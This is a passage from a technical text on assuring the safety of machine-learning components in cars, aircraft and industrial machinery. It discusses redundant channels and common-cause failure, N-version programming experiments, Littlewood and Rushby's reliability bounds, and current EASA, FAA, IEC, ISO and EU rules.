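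How much the second stack adds depends mainly on how it perceives the road, because even a conventional planner needs to know where the pedestrians are. If both stacks get that information from one network, the design is arrangement 3, however well the planner is written. If each stack has its own learned perception, it would be arrangement 5, or 6 if the two systems contribute to one model. A classical stack would provide the backup guard that the assurance depends on in arrangement 2 only if it detects hazards without learned components and can override the network.

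It is unclear whether the second stack can veto the first. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026), a secondary account of a demonstration, reports that the car picks the safer and more comfortable of the two paths, and that an NVIDIA vice-president said it usually picks the network's. A guard rejects any path that breaks a rule, but a component that chooses between two paths might weigh comfort against safety or pick the better of two bad paths. If the car only chooses between paths, the safety argument depends on the component that makes the choice. The article also reports that both stacks run on one chip, so the designers would have to show that a fault in the chip can't disable both.

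In the CLA, a human driver supervises the system and can take over, as the operator in Tempe was supposed to. *Mercedes-Benz Unveils New S-Class Built on NVIDIA DRIVE AV*, an NVIDIA announcement by Soares, describes plans to use the same two-stack design in a robotaxi version of the S-Class. The company calls it "level 4-ready", meaning it is intended to drive itself within set conditions without relying on a person to take over. The fallback would then have to stop the car safely by itself, even when the fault is in the perception it would normally use to find somewhere to stop.

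## Redundant channels and the limits of diversity

NVIDIA's two driving stacks and Mobileye's three sensing subsystems are examples of redundant channels, components meant to catch what the others miss. A demand is an occasion on which the channels have to act, such as a reactor overheating. If each of two channels fails on one demand in 10,000, and their failures are unrelated, both fail on one in 100 million.

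This multiplication is valid only if the channels fail independently, but it is tempting because it turns two modest claims that developers can test into one that would be very hard to test directly. In the chemical reactor example, one frozen pipe disabled both pressure sensors. This was a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several supposedly independent parts.

### Ariane 5's identical backup

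Identical channels protect well against hardware wear, since two sound units rarely fail at the same time. But they don't protect against a software fault, because every copy contains it and fails on the same input.

The Ariane 5 rocket carried two identical units for measuring its motion, one active and one on standby, running the same software. On its first flight, in June 1996, a number related to horizontal speed grew too large for the 16 bits the software reserved for it, and the active unit shut itself down. The main computer could not switch to the standby unit, which had shut down a fraction of a second earlier for the same reason. The computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The rocket broke up less than 40 seconds into the flight sequence.

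The inquiry board reported that the software came from Ariane 4, which gained horizontal speed too slowly to reach the limit, and that the calculation served no purpose after lift-off. The specification required a unit to shut down when it detected such an error, which is sensible if the cause is a random hardware fault, because the backup is then probably healthy.

*GURU* (Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues, 2026) cites nuclear operating experience in which the main common-cause concern is software faults shared by identical copies. The established defence is to make the copies different.

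### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, several teams write programs from one specification without consulting each other, and the system uses the majority answer. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using pairs of separately written programs for the slats and flaps of the A310, and Swedish State Railways was using them for signalling around Gothenburg, where the signals turned red if the two programs disagreed.

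In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported a direct test of whether separately written programs for the same task fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every program. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th, which had already been through several million tests.

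Six of the programs never failed, the worst was right 99% of the time, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But on 1,255 inputs, two or more programs failed. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, that would have happened on about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed.

The mistakes had little to do with where the programmers studied, since each common fault that Knight and Leveson examined appeared in programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the task required. More than one programmer forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The programmer with the most real-time experience, who had worked at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, made several of the same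 mistakes as others.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, who had developed N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that the test was unfair. They called the programming process casual, the programs small and the acceptance tests too few. They argued that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults, and they pointed to a UCLA study in which six teams using six languages produced few identical faults.

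Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the UCLA study counted faults but did not test whether failures coincided. Different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. Knight and Leveson also argued that UCLA's 64-page specification prescribed algorithms and data structures in such detail that the programs had little room to differ.

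Knight and Leveson's reply gives only their side, and they conceded that students writing a few hundred lines each might not represent industry. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, is better evidence against the critics. One of the critics worked on it, and its development method was close to UCLA's. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected the hypothesis that the programs fail independently. Neither side had run a controlled comparison showing that a better process removes coincident failures.

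Diversity still reduced failures. In the 1986 experiment, groups of three programs deciding by majority failed on about 0.00004 of inputs, some 17 times less often than single programs. The rate would have been about 0.000001 if the programs had failed independently. In NASA's study, voting among three programs cut the failure rate from 0.006 to 0.0002.

Diverse software has also performed well in service. As of 2012, when they wrote *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, Littlewood and Rushby knew of no critical failure in the parts of Airbus flight controls that used diverse software. They note that a 2008 accident to an A330 near Learmonth, Australia, came from a poor sensor-filtering algorithm that had no diverse backup.

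Cost used to be the other objection to N-version programming, but language models can now write extra versions cheaply. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports new experiments prompted by this change. These versions may still share mistakes.

### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee had explained coincident failures mathematically before the 1986 paper, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (1985). They imagine all the programs that a population of programmers might write for a task, and measure the difficulty of each input x by θ(x), the proportion of those programs that fail on it.

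If two programs are random, separate picks from the population, the chance that both fail on input x is θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in use gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

E[θ] is the average failure probability of a single program, so the squared term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The variance, which measures how unevenly difficulty is spread across inputs, adds to this probability. The two programs fail independently only if every input is equally difficult.

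Suppose that 1% of demands are hard, that 1% of programs fail on each hard demand, and that no program fails on the others. A program's average failure probability is 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁴. The probability that two programs both fail on a demand is 0.01 × 0.01² = 10⁻⁶, a hundred times the 10⁻⁸ expected if their failures were independent. When one program fails, the demand must be hard, so the other's chance of failing rises from one in 10,000 to one in 100.

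Adding more programs helps less than expected for the same reason. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, about 99% of inputs are easy for all programs, and a tenth of the programs fail on the hardest inputs. Majority voting then needs 17 programs to reduce the failure rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴ for a single program to below 10⁻⁹, whereas five would be enough if programs failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee assumed this spread of difficulty rather than measuring it. If more than half the population of programs fails on some inputs, majority voting makes failure on those inputs more likely, and adding more programs makes it more likely still.

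Engineers can improve on random picks by making the channels different on purpose. Nuclear designers, for example, let one channel watch temperature and another pressure. If A and B come from different development methods, the variance in the formula becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the demands that are hard for A tend to be easy for B, the covariance is negative and the pair fails less often than it would if A and B failed independently. But assessors don't know the covariance. To show with 95% confidence that a pair fails less than once in a million demands, they would have to run it through three million demands without a joint failure. That would test the pair as one system and give no credit for its diversity. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli therefore conclude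 that experiments can't justify assuming independence at the very low failure rates that critical systems need.

### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby get around the covariance by asking whether one of the channels has any design faults. Their work began with the protection system of Britain's Sizewell B nuclear plant, which has two channels, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary channel has about 100,000 lines of software, and nobody thought it plausible to claim that all of it was correct. It had to fail on no more than one demand in 1,000. The secondary channel is hard-wired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software. It is simple enough that it might have no design faults.

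Call the complex channel A and the simple one B. B is *perfect* if it will never fail to act when safety requires it, however long it runs. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and p_B the probability that B is not perfect. If B is perfect, the system can't fail. If B is imperfect, Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that B fails every time A does. Then

P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect) = p_A × p_B.

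The multiplication is sound here because whether B is perfect doesn't vary from demand to demand. If A fails, the demand was probably hard, which makes an imperfect B more likely to fail too. But a hard demand doesn't change whether B contains a fault, and the bound already assumes that a faulty B fails whenever A does.

With p_A = 10⁻³ and p_B = 10⁻², the bound is 10⁻⁵. The system has a 99% chance of never failing from a design fault and a 1% chance of failing as often as once in 1,000 demands, so the owner of one plant should not expect to observe a failure rate of 10⁻⁵.

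### Evidence for perfection

Assessors can estimate p_A by realistic testing, down to about 10⁻⁴. No count of failures can supply p_B, which is a judgement about whether B has any fault. The evidence that Littlewood and Rushby look for includes:

- a formal specification, with good reason to think that it captures the safety properties that matter
- a machine-checked proof that the implementation meets the specification
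- a design simple enough for such analysis to cover the whole channel, including its sensors
- tests without a single failure.

A single failure during this final assessment invalidates the claim, and the developers have to replace the whole channel. Littlewood and Rushby consider values of p_B between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but they acknowledge that nobody has experience assessing such a number. A trained network known to make mistakes can serve only as channel A. If developers pair two such networks, assessors still don't know the covariance, as with diverse perception in cars.

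### Shared causes set the floor

The assessors' two estimates can still be linked. If A fails in testing because its developers misunderstood a requirement, the assessors may reasonably wonder whether B's developers misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put such doubts into a separate term, C, the probability of a fault common to both channels:

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × p_A × p_B.

British nuclear guidance recommends claiming no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults. With that value for C, and 10⁻³ and 10⁻² for the channels, the total is about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ reduces their product a thousandfold, to 10⁻⁸, but the total only falls to about 10⁻⁵. Improving either channel further barely lowers the total unless the assessors also become more confident that the channels share no cause of failure.

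*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) avoids C by asking for a confidence level on each claim. Assessors multiply the claimed bounds and add the doubts. If they are 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is, they can be 85% sure that the system fails less than once in 100 million demands. The remaining 15% doubt that the system meets this bound is a lot when a failure would be catastrophic.

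A similar formula applies to a guard that monitors a system in continuous operation. The rate of undetected failures is at most M + F × p_B, where M is the rate of failures from parts that the guard and the operating channel share, F is the operating channel's failure rate, and p_B is the probability that the guard is imperfect. If a learned controller breaks a safety rule once in 1,000 hours and p_B is 10⁻³, then F × p_B is one failure in a million hours. But if the controller and guard both read an altimeter that causes both to fail once in 100,000 hours, the bound is about eleven times as high, almost all of it due to the altimeter.

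An incident on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005 shows how designers can create a shared cause of failure. Engines lost power because the tanks feeding them had run dry, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers managed the fuel, and the one judged healthier was in control, but a fault prevented its commands from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the design suppressed its warning unless both computers had failed, probably to avoid false alarms. The same flawed test of a computer's health therefore disabled both the control and the alarm. Littlewood and Rushby suggest monitoring how the fuel is distributed between tanks instead, which would have revealed the problem much earlier.

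A guard can also be perfect and still do harm. On American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997, a guard treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data and reset the equipment. The aircraft was stalling and was in fact rolling that fast, so the reset blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The guard did what its designers specified, but p_B doesn't cover whether the specification was right.

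### Making demands rarer

Like a Simplex fallback, a protection system fails less often if it has to act less often. If demands arise at rate d, Littlewood and Rushby's bound becomes

failure rate ≤ d × (C + p_A × p_B).

Nuclear plants place control and limitation systems before the shutdown system to reduce d. If a pump supplying water to the steam generators stops and the control system can't keep the plant steady, a limitation system can cut the reactor's power to what the remaining pumps support. The shutdown system acts only if that isn't enough.

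Suppose the shutdown system would face one demand a year and has a 2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of failing on each demand. It would fail about once in 50,000 years. If the limitation system handles nine disturbances out of ten, the shutdown system would fail about once in 500,000 years. This argument doesn't require proof that the limitation system is perfect or independent, because the plant's operators can count how many demands still reach the shutdown system.

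Engineers do need to check which demands reach the shutdown system. If the limitation system handles the nine easy disturbances out of every ten and passes on the hard one, and the shutdown system fails only on hard ones, the failure rate stays at once in 50,000 years. There are a tenth as many demands, but each is ten times as likely to end in failure. The shutdown system's tests therefore have to use the kinds of demand that get past the limitation system, not the plant's overall mix of disturbances.

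## Rules for machine learning in aircraft and industrial machinery

Under Littlewood and Rushby's argument, a trained network can serve only as the complex channel, with a simpler channel to cover its failures. Regulators have had to decide whether to allow more. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is willing to accept a network inside functions of moderate criticality if the network's developers can produce new kinds of evidence about the training. The main industrial standard discourages putting a network inside a safety function but makes it easy to put one alongside it. Many of the rules in both fields are still in draft.

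### Authority and harm are separate scales

EASA published the second issue of its concept paper, EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, in March 2024. The paper isn't binding, but EASA can use it as a basis for the conditions it sets in a particular certification project. It keeps aviation's usual integrity levels and adds a scale for how much authority the system has. The taxiing examples here are illustrations:

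| AI level | Who decides and acts | Taxiing to the runway |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The pilot, with better information | A display highlights taxiway signs in fog |
| 1B | The pilot, with help in choosing | The system suggests a route |
| 2A | The system does tasks assigned in advance, under the pilot's oversight | It steers along a route the pilot chose |
| 2B | The system and pilot share the task and redivide it as they go | They replan together around a blocked taxiway |
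| 3A | The system, with a human safeguarding it | The aircraft taxis itself while somebody monitors remotely |
| 3B | The system alone | Nobody monitors |

A system with a low AI level can still be dangerous. A level 1A display that highlights the wrong sign in fog could lead a pilot onto an active runway, even though the pilot makes every decision. The assumption that the crew will catch a mistake needs its own evidence, as the MCAS accidents showed.

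EASA's limit on criticality applies at every AI level. For networks trained on labelled examples (supervised learning), it initially will not accept components that contain anything at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. For networks that look for patterns in unlabelled data, it will accept only level D. EASA explains that it has little operating experience with its own guidance, and that there is still no agreed way to meet some of the hardest objectives.

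The hours of testing required suggest a similar limit, though EASA doesn't give this as a reason. To show with 95% confidence that a component meets the ceiling for a major failure condition, one in 100,000 hours, testers need about 300,000 failure-free hours. A hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year each could log those hours in a year with the network switched on but not in control. The same fleet would need a century to log enough hours for a hazardous condition.

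### Learning assurance

Tracing requirements and measuring code coverage provide little assurance about a neural network, so EASA adds *learning assurance*, which is planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process. This work is meant to show that the component performs as required, including on inputs that were not in its training data.

The work applies to what EASA calls an AI/ML constituent, the network plus the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. For a network that finds the runway in camera images during an approach, it would go roughly like this:

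1. The engineers define the operating conditions of the whole system, such as daylight approaches to paved runways. They then write a much more detailed operational design domain for the constituent, with ranges for distance, sun angle, haze, camera tilt and runway width.
2. They collect images that cover those ranges, check the labels, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. They train the network, record how they did it, and freeze the result.
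4. They measure its performance on the separate images, and check how much small disturbances change its answers.
5. They convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion, which may round its weights, hasn't made it worse.
6. They apply the ordinary software and hardware standards to the rest, and then test the complete system.

Engineers traditionally draw development as a V that goes down from requirements to code and back up through tests. EASA adds a second V for the data and the training, and calls the result a W.

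One objective asks for quantified bounds on generalisation, meaning how much worse the network may do in service than on the data its developers have. Suppose they test one frozen network on n independent images that it has never seen. With 95% confidence, its true error rate exceeds the measured rate by no more than

√(ln 20 / 2n).

A margin of one percentage point requires about 15,000 images. That many are easy to collect, since they amount to about eight minutes of video, but frames from the same approach are far from independent.

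Using the training images as evidence is much harder, because the developers chose the weights to fit them. A simple bound must therefore cover every network that training could have produced, so ln 20 becomes ln 20 + ln H, where H is the number of possible networks. A small network with 13,305 weights of 32 bits each has 2^425,760 possible settings, so the same one-point margin would take about 1.5 billion images. More refined bounds exist, but they can easily be too loose to be useful for a large network.

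Neither calculation helps with conditions that nobody thought to list. If the operational design domain omits closed runways marked with a large painted cross, engineers can fully cover every listed range and still have a network that guides the aircraft toward a closed runway. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) also notes that regulators have issued no guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet these objectives.

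### What a safety net can make up for

EASA expects that developers will sometimes be unable to explain a network or assure its training completely, and in those cases asks them to consider "safety risk mitigation". The main example is a "safety net", a guard that can switch from the network to a conventional backup, as in Simplex. EASA thinks this is more likely to be necessary when the system has more authority or a more critical function. The guard and backup may need to be independent of the network, and developers must include them in the system's safety assessment.

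EASA lets developers use the safety net to make up for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, but not for gaps in the safety assessment or the security analysis. Developers must still work out which failures are dangerous, even if they install a backup.

EASA also forbids reducing the assurance level of items *within* an AI/ML constituent, but how much this restricts the architecture depends on how the rule is read. Suppose a network steers an aircraft in a function whose failure would be catastrophic, with an independent level A guard. ARP4754, the aviation guidelines on assigning levels, allows the other part of such a pair to be as low as level C. On a narrow reading, EASA only forbids developers from using a small checker inside the constituent to justify a lower level for the network next to it. An external guard could then still justify level C for the whole constituent, which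 is within EASA's limit.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer read the rule more strictly in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, which would all have to follow the rule. They say a network gets no reduction in level for being part of a larger system. If that means the network takes the level of the function it serves, then the steering network is level A, and EASA won't accept it no matter how good the guard is. The narrow reading seems closer to the wording, but an applicant would want EASA's answer in writing before designing anything around it. EASA says it will revisit the restriction as experience accumulates.

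### The FAA starts with one small network

The FAA settles details project by project, in issue papers that record how an applicant will show compliance, rather than writing general rules first. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance sets principles, such as using existing certification methods unless they are clearly inadequate and starting with functions that can do little harm. The roadmap also distinguishes *learned* systems, which developers freeze before use, from *learning* systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA's first approvals will cover only learned systems.

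The best-documented project is a Collins Aerospace function that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins replaced a slow conventional algorithm with a compact neural network. The function is level D, the lowest level with any software objectives, because the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network, the conditions in which it would operate, the training data and the test results, and the FAA accepted a method for showing that this evidence satisfied its rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, the FAA did not reduce its requirements for the network even though it was only one component of a larger piece of software.

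The project is a useful precedent for the paperwork, but it was chosen to be easy, so it is weak evidence that the method would work for a network that pilots depend on. The engineers could also use the original algorithm to get the correct answer for any input they wanted to check, which is not possible in most machine learning projects.

The FAA wants applicants to set requirements for measurable properties of the finished network. For the altitude function, these would include how closely its recommendations match the algorithm's, what error to expect on new flights and with what statistical confidence, and whether the data cover the full range of aircraft weights and temperatures. Another requirement would cover sensitivity, because a slight change in the aircraft's recorded weight should not move the recommended altitude by thousands of feet. The FAA also wants to know how the network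 behaves outside its intended conditions.

### Drafts and dates

This emphasis on the finished network has led the FAA to disagree with the main draft standard. SAE International and its European counterpart, EUROCAE, formed a joint committee in 2019, which reviewed the problem in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE International, 2021). The committee is now writing a process standard for machine learning, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. The draft adopts the W-shaped process and learning assurance. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is concerned that it concentrates on how developers work and not enough on evaluating what they produce.

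The committee has repeatedly needed more time. SAE International and EUROCAE's August 2025 slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324*, gave June 2026 as the publication target. By October 2026, the committee's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. A companion report on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, has a target of June 2027. Bezzecchi and colleagues say the first release will cover only levels C and D, because the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for A or B.

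EASA's binding rules are also incomplete. EASA (2026) told a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026 where its main documents stood:

- *Issue 02* of the concept paper, from March 2024, is the latest finished guidance.
- *Proposed Issue 03* came out on 3 June 2026, and consultation on it closed on 12 August. As EASA describes it, the draft adds reinforcement learning, rule-based AI and level 3 systems, whose users may be remote or absent.
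- *NPA 2025-07*, a notice of proposed amendment published on 10 November 2025, is the first step towards regulation. It proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU's AI Act.

The notice sets up a general framework but doesn't yet connect it to the rules for particular parts of aviation. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second notice would do so in 2026, but EASA's September list of recent work doesn't include one. EASA told the trade publisher Halldale, for its *Navigating the Runway*, that the proposal keeps an initial limit on criticality and bans learning during operation. Developers may retrain a network offline and introduce the new version as a controlled change. The network therefore stays the same between updates, which removes one of the problems with relying on a service record.

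Rules for large language models are further behind. Issue 02 includes these models in EASA's overall plan but excludes them from the scope of the document itself, and EASA listed them among the emerging technologies for discussion at its September 2026 conference on AI.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to networks and partly back

The collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, whose networks appeared earlier in the F-16 simulations, is aviation's most studied case of trying to prove something about a learned component. The original design uses a table of scores instead of learning. Engineers calculate in advance how good each piece of advice would be in each situation and store the results in the table. The advice is one of five options: no turn needed, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. In flight, the software looks up the scores for the current situation and picks the advice with the best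 score.

The table took more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft computers. Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to reproduce it, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time until the two aircraft reach the same height. Each takes five inputs, such as distance and relative heading, and has six layers of 50 units. Each network has 13,305 weights, for a total of about 600,000. At four bytes per weight, they take 2.4 megabytes, nearly a thousand times less than the table.

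In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, a program for proving properties of neural networks in which each unit outputs either a weighted sum of its inputs or zero, whichever is larger. Fixing which units output zero turns the whole network into a linear formula, so ordinary methods can check a property such as "this score is never the best". With 300 units there are 2^300 ways to fix them, far too many to try, so Reluplex considers a unit's two cases separately only when the proof requires it.

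Reluplex proved that the relevant networks never advise "no turn needed" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching, for distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet and certain ranges of speed and angle. After advising a weak left turn with plenty of vertical separation, the system was supposed to either continue with that advice or report no conflict, but Reluplex found an input for which one network did neither.

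These proofs concern single answers, while a collision depends on a whole sequence of answers and manoeuvres. In 2022, Stanley Bak and Hoang-Dung Tran analysed such sequences and found starting positions from which the networks led to a collision, even with favourable assumptions such as perfect sensors, aircraft that followed the advice instantly and an intruder that flew straight. The networks were an early prototype, so the result doesn't show that ACAS Xu itself is unsafe. It does show that a system can be unsafe even after its designer has proved a list of sensible properties about its networks.

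Another approach is to prove that the networks match the table. In 2021, Mathieu Damour and colleagues proposed a hybrid design that divides the possible situations into small boxes. For each box, a verification tool tries to prove that the network gives only advice that the table would also allow there. The designers keep the parts of the original table that cover the boxes where the proof fails. In flight, a simple component checks which box the aircraft is in and uses the network if the proof succeeded for that box, or the table if it failed.

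The designers settle before take-off whether each answer is good, so the guard never has to judge that in flight. It needs only the measurements that the table already needed. However, if the proof failed for 5% of a 2-gigabyte table, the safety net would take 100 megabytes of memory, over 40 times as much as the networks. The failures would probably cluster where two pieces of advice score almost equally, because a tiny error in the network can swap their order. Any flaws in the table remain, but the people who certified it have already accepted them.

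The design needs a complete specification to compare the network with. ACAS Xu has one because the table existed before the network, as the algorithm did at Collins. A network that recognises runways or people has no such table, so the engineers couldn't know which boxes to keep.

### What IEC 61508 recommends against

The software part of IEC 61508, the general industrial standard, lists techniques and rates each one for each safety integrity level (SIL). The 2010 edition makes no recommendation for or against artificial intelligence at SIL 1 and grades it "not recommended" at SIL 2, 3 and 4. Developers may still use a technique that is not recommended, but they have to justify it during safety planning and agree the justification with their assessor.

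This entry's full title is "artificial intelligence – fault correction". It covers systems that predict faults and respond to them during operation, and the accompanying description refers to rules derived from the specification. The entry is therefore weak evidence of how the standard treats a modern image classifier, though people often cite it as a ruling on neural networks. The standard's other requirements at those levels, such as traceable requirements and analysable code, are a larger obstacle.

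IEC 61508 is much less strict about components outside the safety function. In the earlier chemical reactor example, a network could run the ordinary control system, and the separate shutdown system would still provide the safety function.

The engineers still need a credible estimate of how often the network will put the reactor in danger. If they can support only one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, and the tolerable rate of accidents is one in 100 million hours, the shutdown system may fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. SIL 3 guarantees only a limit of one in 1,000. Although the rules readily permit an opaque controller here, the engineers would have to improve the network, add another independent layer of protection or look for a SIL 4 system, which is rare in practice.

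### A robot in the ISO/IEC grid

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report published in January 2024, addresses machine learning directly. A technical report can't impose requirements, so nobody can certify a product against it. The report classifies each use of AI by the role the AI has and by how well existing methods can assure the technology.

A robot arm that stacks boxes in a factory can illustrate the roles, which the report calls usage levels:

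| Usage level | Role of the AI | In the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety-related system, and can make its decisions automatically | A camera network detects people and stops the arm |
| A2 | Part of the safety-related system, but can't make its decisions automatically | A network reports wear in the brake to a technician |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the system, with or without automatic decisions in the result | A tool helps write or test the stopping logic |
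| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A network plans the arm's movements, and so affects how often the stop has to act |
| D | Outside the safety function and well enough separated not to affect it | A network counts boxes on another computer |

Technology is Class I if existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it. It is Class II if they aren't, but engineers can identify properties it needs and methods to establish them. It is Class III if nobody knows a suitable set of methods.

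The camera network that stops the arm is at usage level A1. It is probably Class II if its developers train it in advance, freeze it, and restrict it to one cell with fixed lighting and a fixed camera. They would have to choose the properties that matter, such as detecting people who are crouching or carrying boxes, and find methods to demonstrate each one. The report lists candidates but sets no threshold for what is sufficient. If the network kept learning from its own footage, it would be much closer to Class III, for which the grid offers no accepted route except at level D.

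The easier option is to change the network's role. The designers give the safety function to a conventional laser scanner and use the camera only to slow the arm when somebody is a few metres away, which moves the network from A1 to C. Machine-safety standards assume that people walk at 1.6 m/s, so if the arm takes half a second to stop, the scanner has to trigger the stop when somebody is still 0.8 metres away, plus an allowance for reaching. If the network misses a person, the scanner stops the arm abruptly, and the factory loses some production.

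This is the same arrangement as the limitation system in a nuclear plant, and it keeps the network useful. The designers must set the scanner's distance for an arm moving at full speed, since the camera might fail to slow it. A common mistake would be to calculate the distance for an arm that has already slowed, which would inadvertently make the safety function depend on the network again.

ISO and IEC have been drafting a successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. It is a technical specification, so unlike the report, it can contain requirements that an assessor can check. Whether it makes A1 practical will depend mostly on the methods it gives developers for demonstrating the Class II properties.

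### The EU Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. It specifies who has to check the machine, but not what integrity level a neural network can reach.

Manufacturers of most machinery can assess their own products. The regulation lists some exceptions that require an independent body, even if the manufacturer has followed every relevant standard. They include safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machines with such systems built in. The camera that stops the robot could fall under this rule, but the one that only slows it should not, because the scanner provides the safety function.

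The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". A narrow reading covers only systems that continue to learn in the factory, while a wider reading also covers a network that developers trained and then froze, because its behaviour evolved from data. The difference matters to manufacturers because nearly every learned safety component on sale is frozen. A cautious manufacturer would plan for the independent assessment.

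Control systems with self-evolving behaviour must also be designed so that they do not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space. The manufacturer has to set limits on the safety functions in the risk assessment, and neither the machine nor its operators may change settings in ways that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning. It must be possible to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. A conventional guard is well suited to enforcing the movement limits, because it needs only a few position sensors to keep a robot arm within them, whatever the network commands.

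### Inside the safety function or beside it

The regimes differ most in what they do with a learned component that has a good guard:

| Rules | Learned part inside the safety function | Learned part beside it |
|---|---|---|
| EASA, Issue 02 | Up to level C with supervised learning, D with unsupervised | Still needs assurance to the level of its own function |
| FAA | Project by project, with one documented case at level D | Existing rules apply |
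| IEC 61508 | No recommendation at SIL 1, not recommended above | Allowed, if the claimed failure rate is modest and the protection is separate |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Possible for Classes I and II, with no accepted route for Class III | Level C needs analysis, and level D needs good separation |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Allowed, with independent assessment if it is "self-evolving" | The manufacturer can usually assess it |

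The aircraft and industrial limits on machine learning inside the safety function are closer than they look. Level C corresponds to failures that may occur at most about once in 100,000 hours. SIL 1, in continuous operation, covers dangerous failure rates from one in 100,000 hours down to one in a million hours. The scales measure different things, so one shouldn't be converted into the other, but both sets of rules become more restrictive at roughly the point where testing alone stops being practical.

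The rules for industrial machinery and aircraft can differ even for networks that do similar jobs. Consider a network that controls the pressure in a reactor and another that controls the pressure in an aircraft cabin, each with an independent relief valve to prevent a burst. In the factory, the safety argument relies on the relief valve and shutdown system, so the developers can train the network however they like, provided that it doesn't cause too many shutdowns. In the aircraft, the valve prevents the cabin from bursting but can't maintain pressure if the network lets the air out. Losing cabin pressure is also a hazard, so the network has a safety function of its own and needs learning assurance.

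This difference is mostly between factories and aircraft, and only partly between regulators. If a guard can stop a reactor, safety depends almost entirely on the guard. In an aircraft, safety still depends partly on the network unless a conventional backup can do the same job.

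## Machine learning in road vehicles under ISO/PAS 8800 and UL 4600

A self-driving car is more like the aircraft cabin than the reactor. It can usually stop, but it must first detect the danger, and most designs use a trained network for that. A guard can take over only part of the detection, so the network still has a safety function.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers the evidence that developers need about the AI element itself, while UL 4600 covers the argument that the whole vehicle is safe. UL 4600 does not prescribe an architecture for achieving that safety.

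### When every part works as built

Suppose the neural network that processes a car's camera images misses a pedestrian in a dark coat at dusk. The processor does every calculation correctly, the program has no bugs, and the weights are exactly the ones the developers released. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, so it doesn't cover this failure. As with MCAS, implementing the same design more rigorously wouldn't help.

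ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards of this kind under the name safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). A limit on what the system can do, or a gap in its specification, can become dangerous under a triggering condition, in this case dusk and a dark coat. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse. Developers look for triggering conditions, decide how much risk is acceptable, and test the vehicle in the relevant scenarios.

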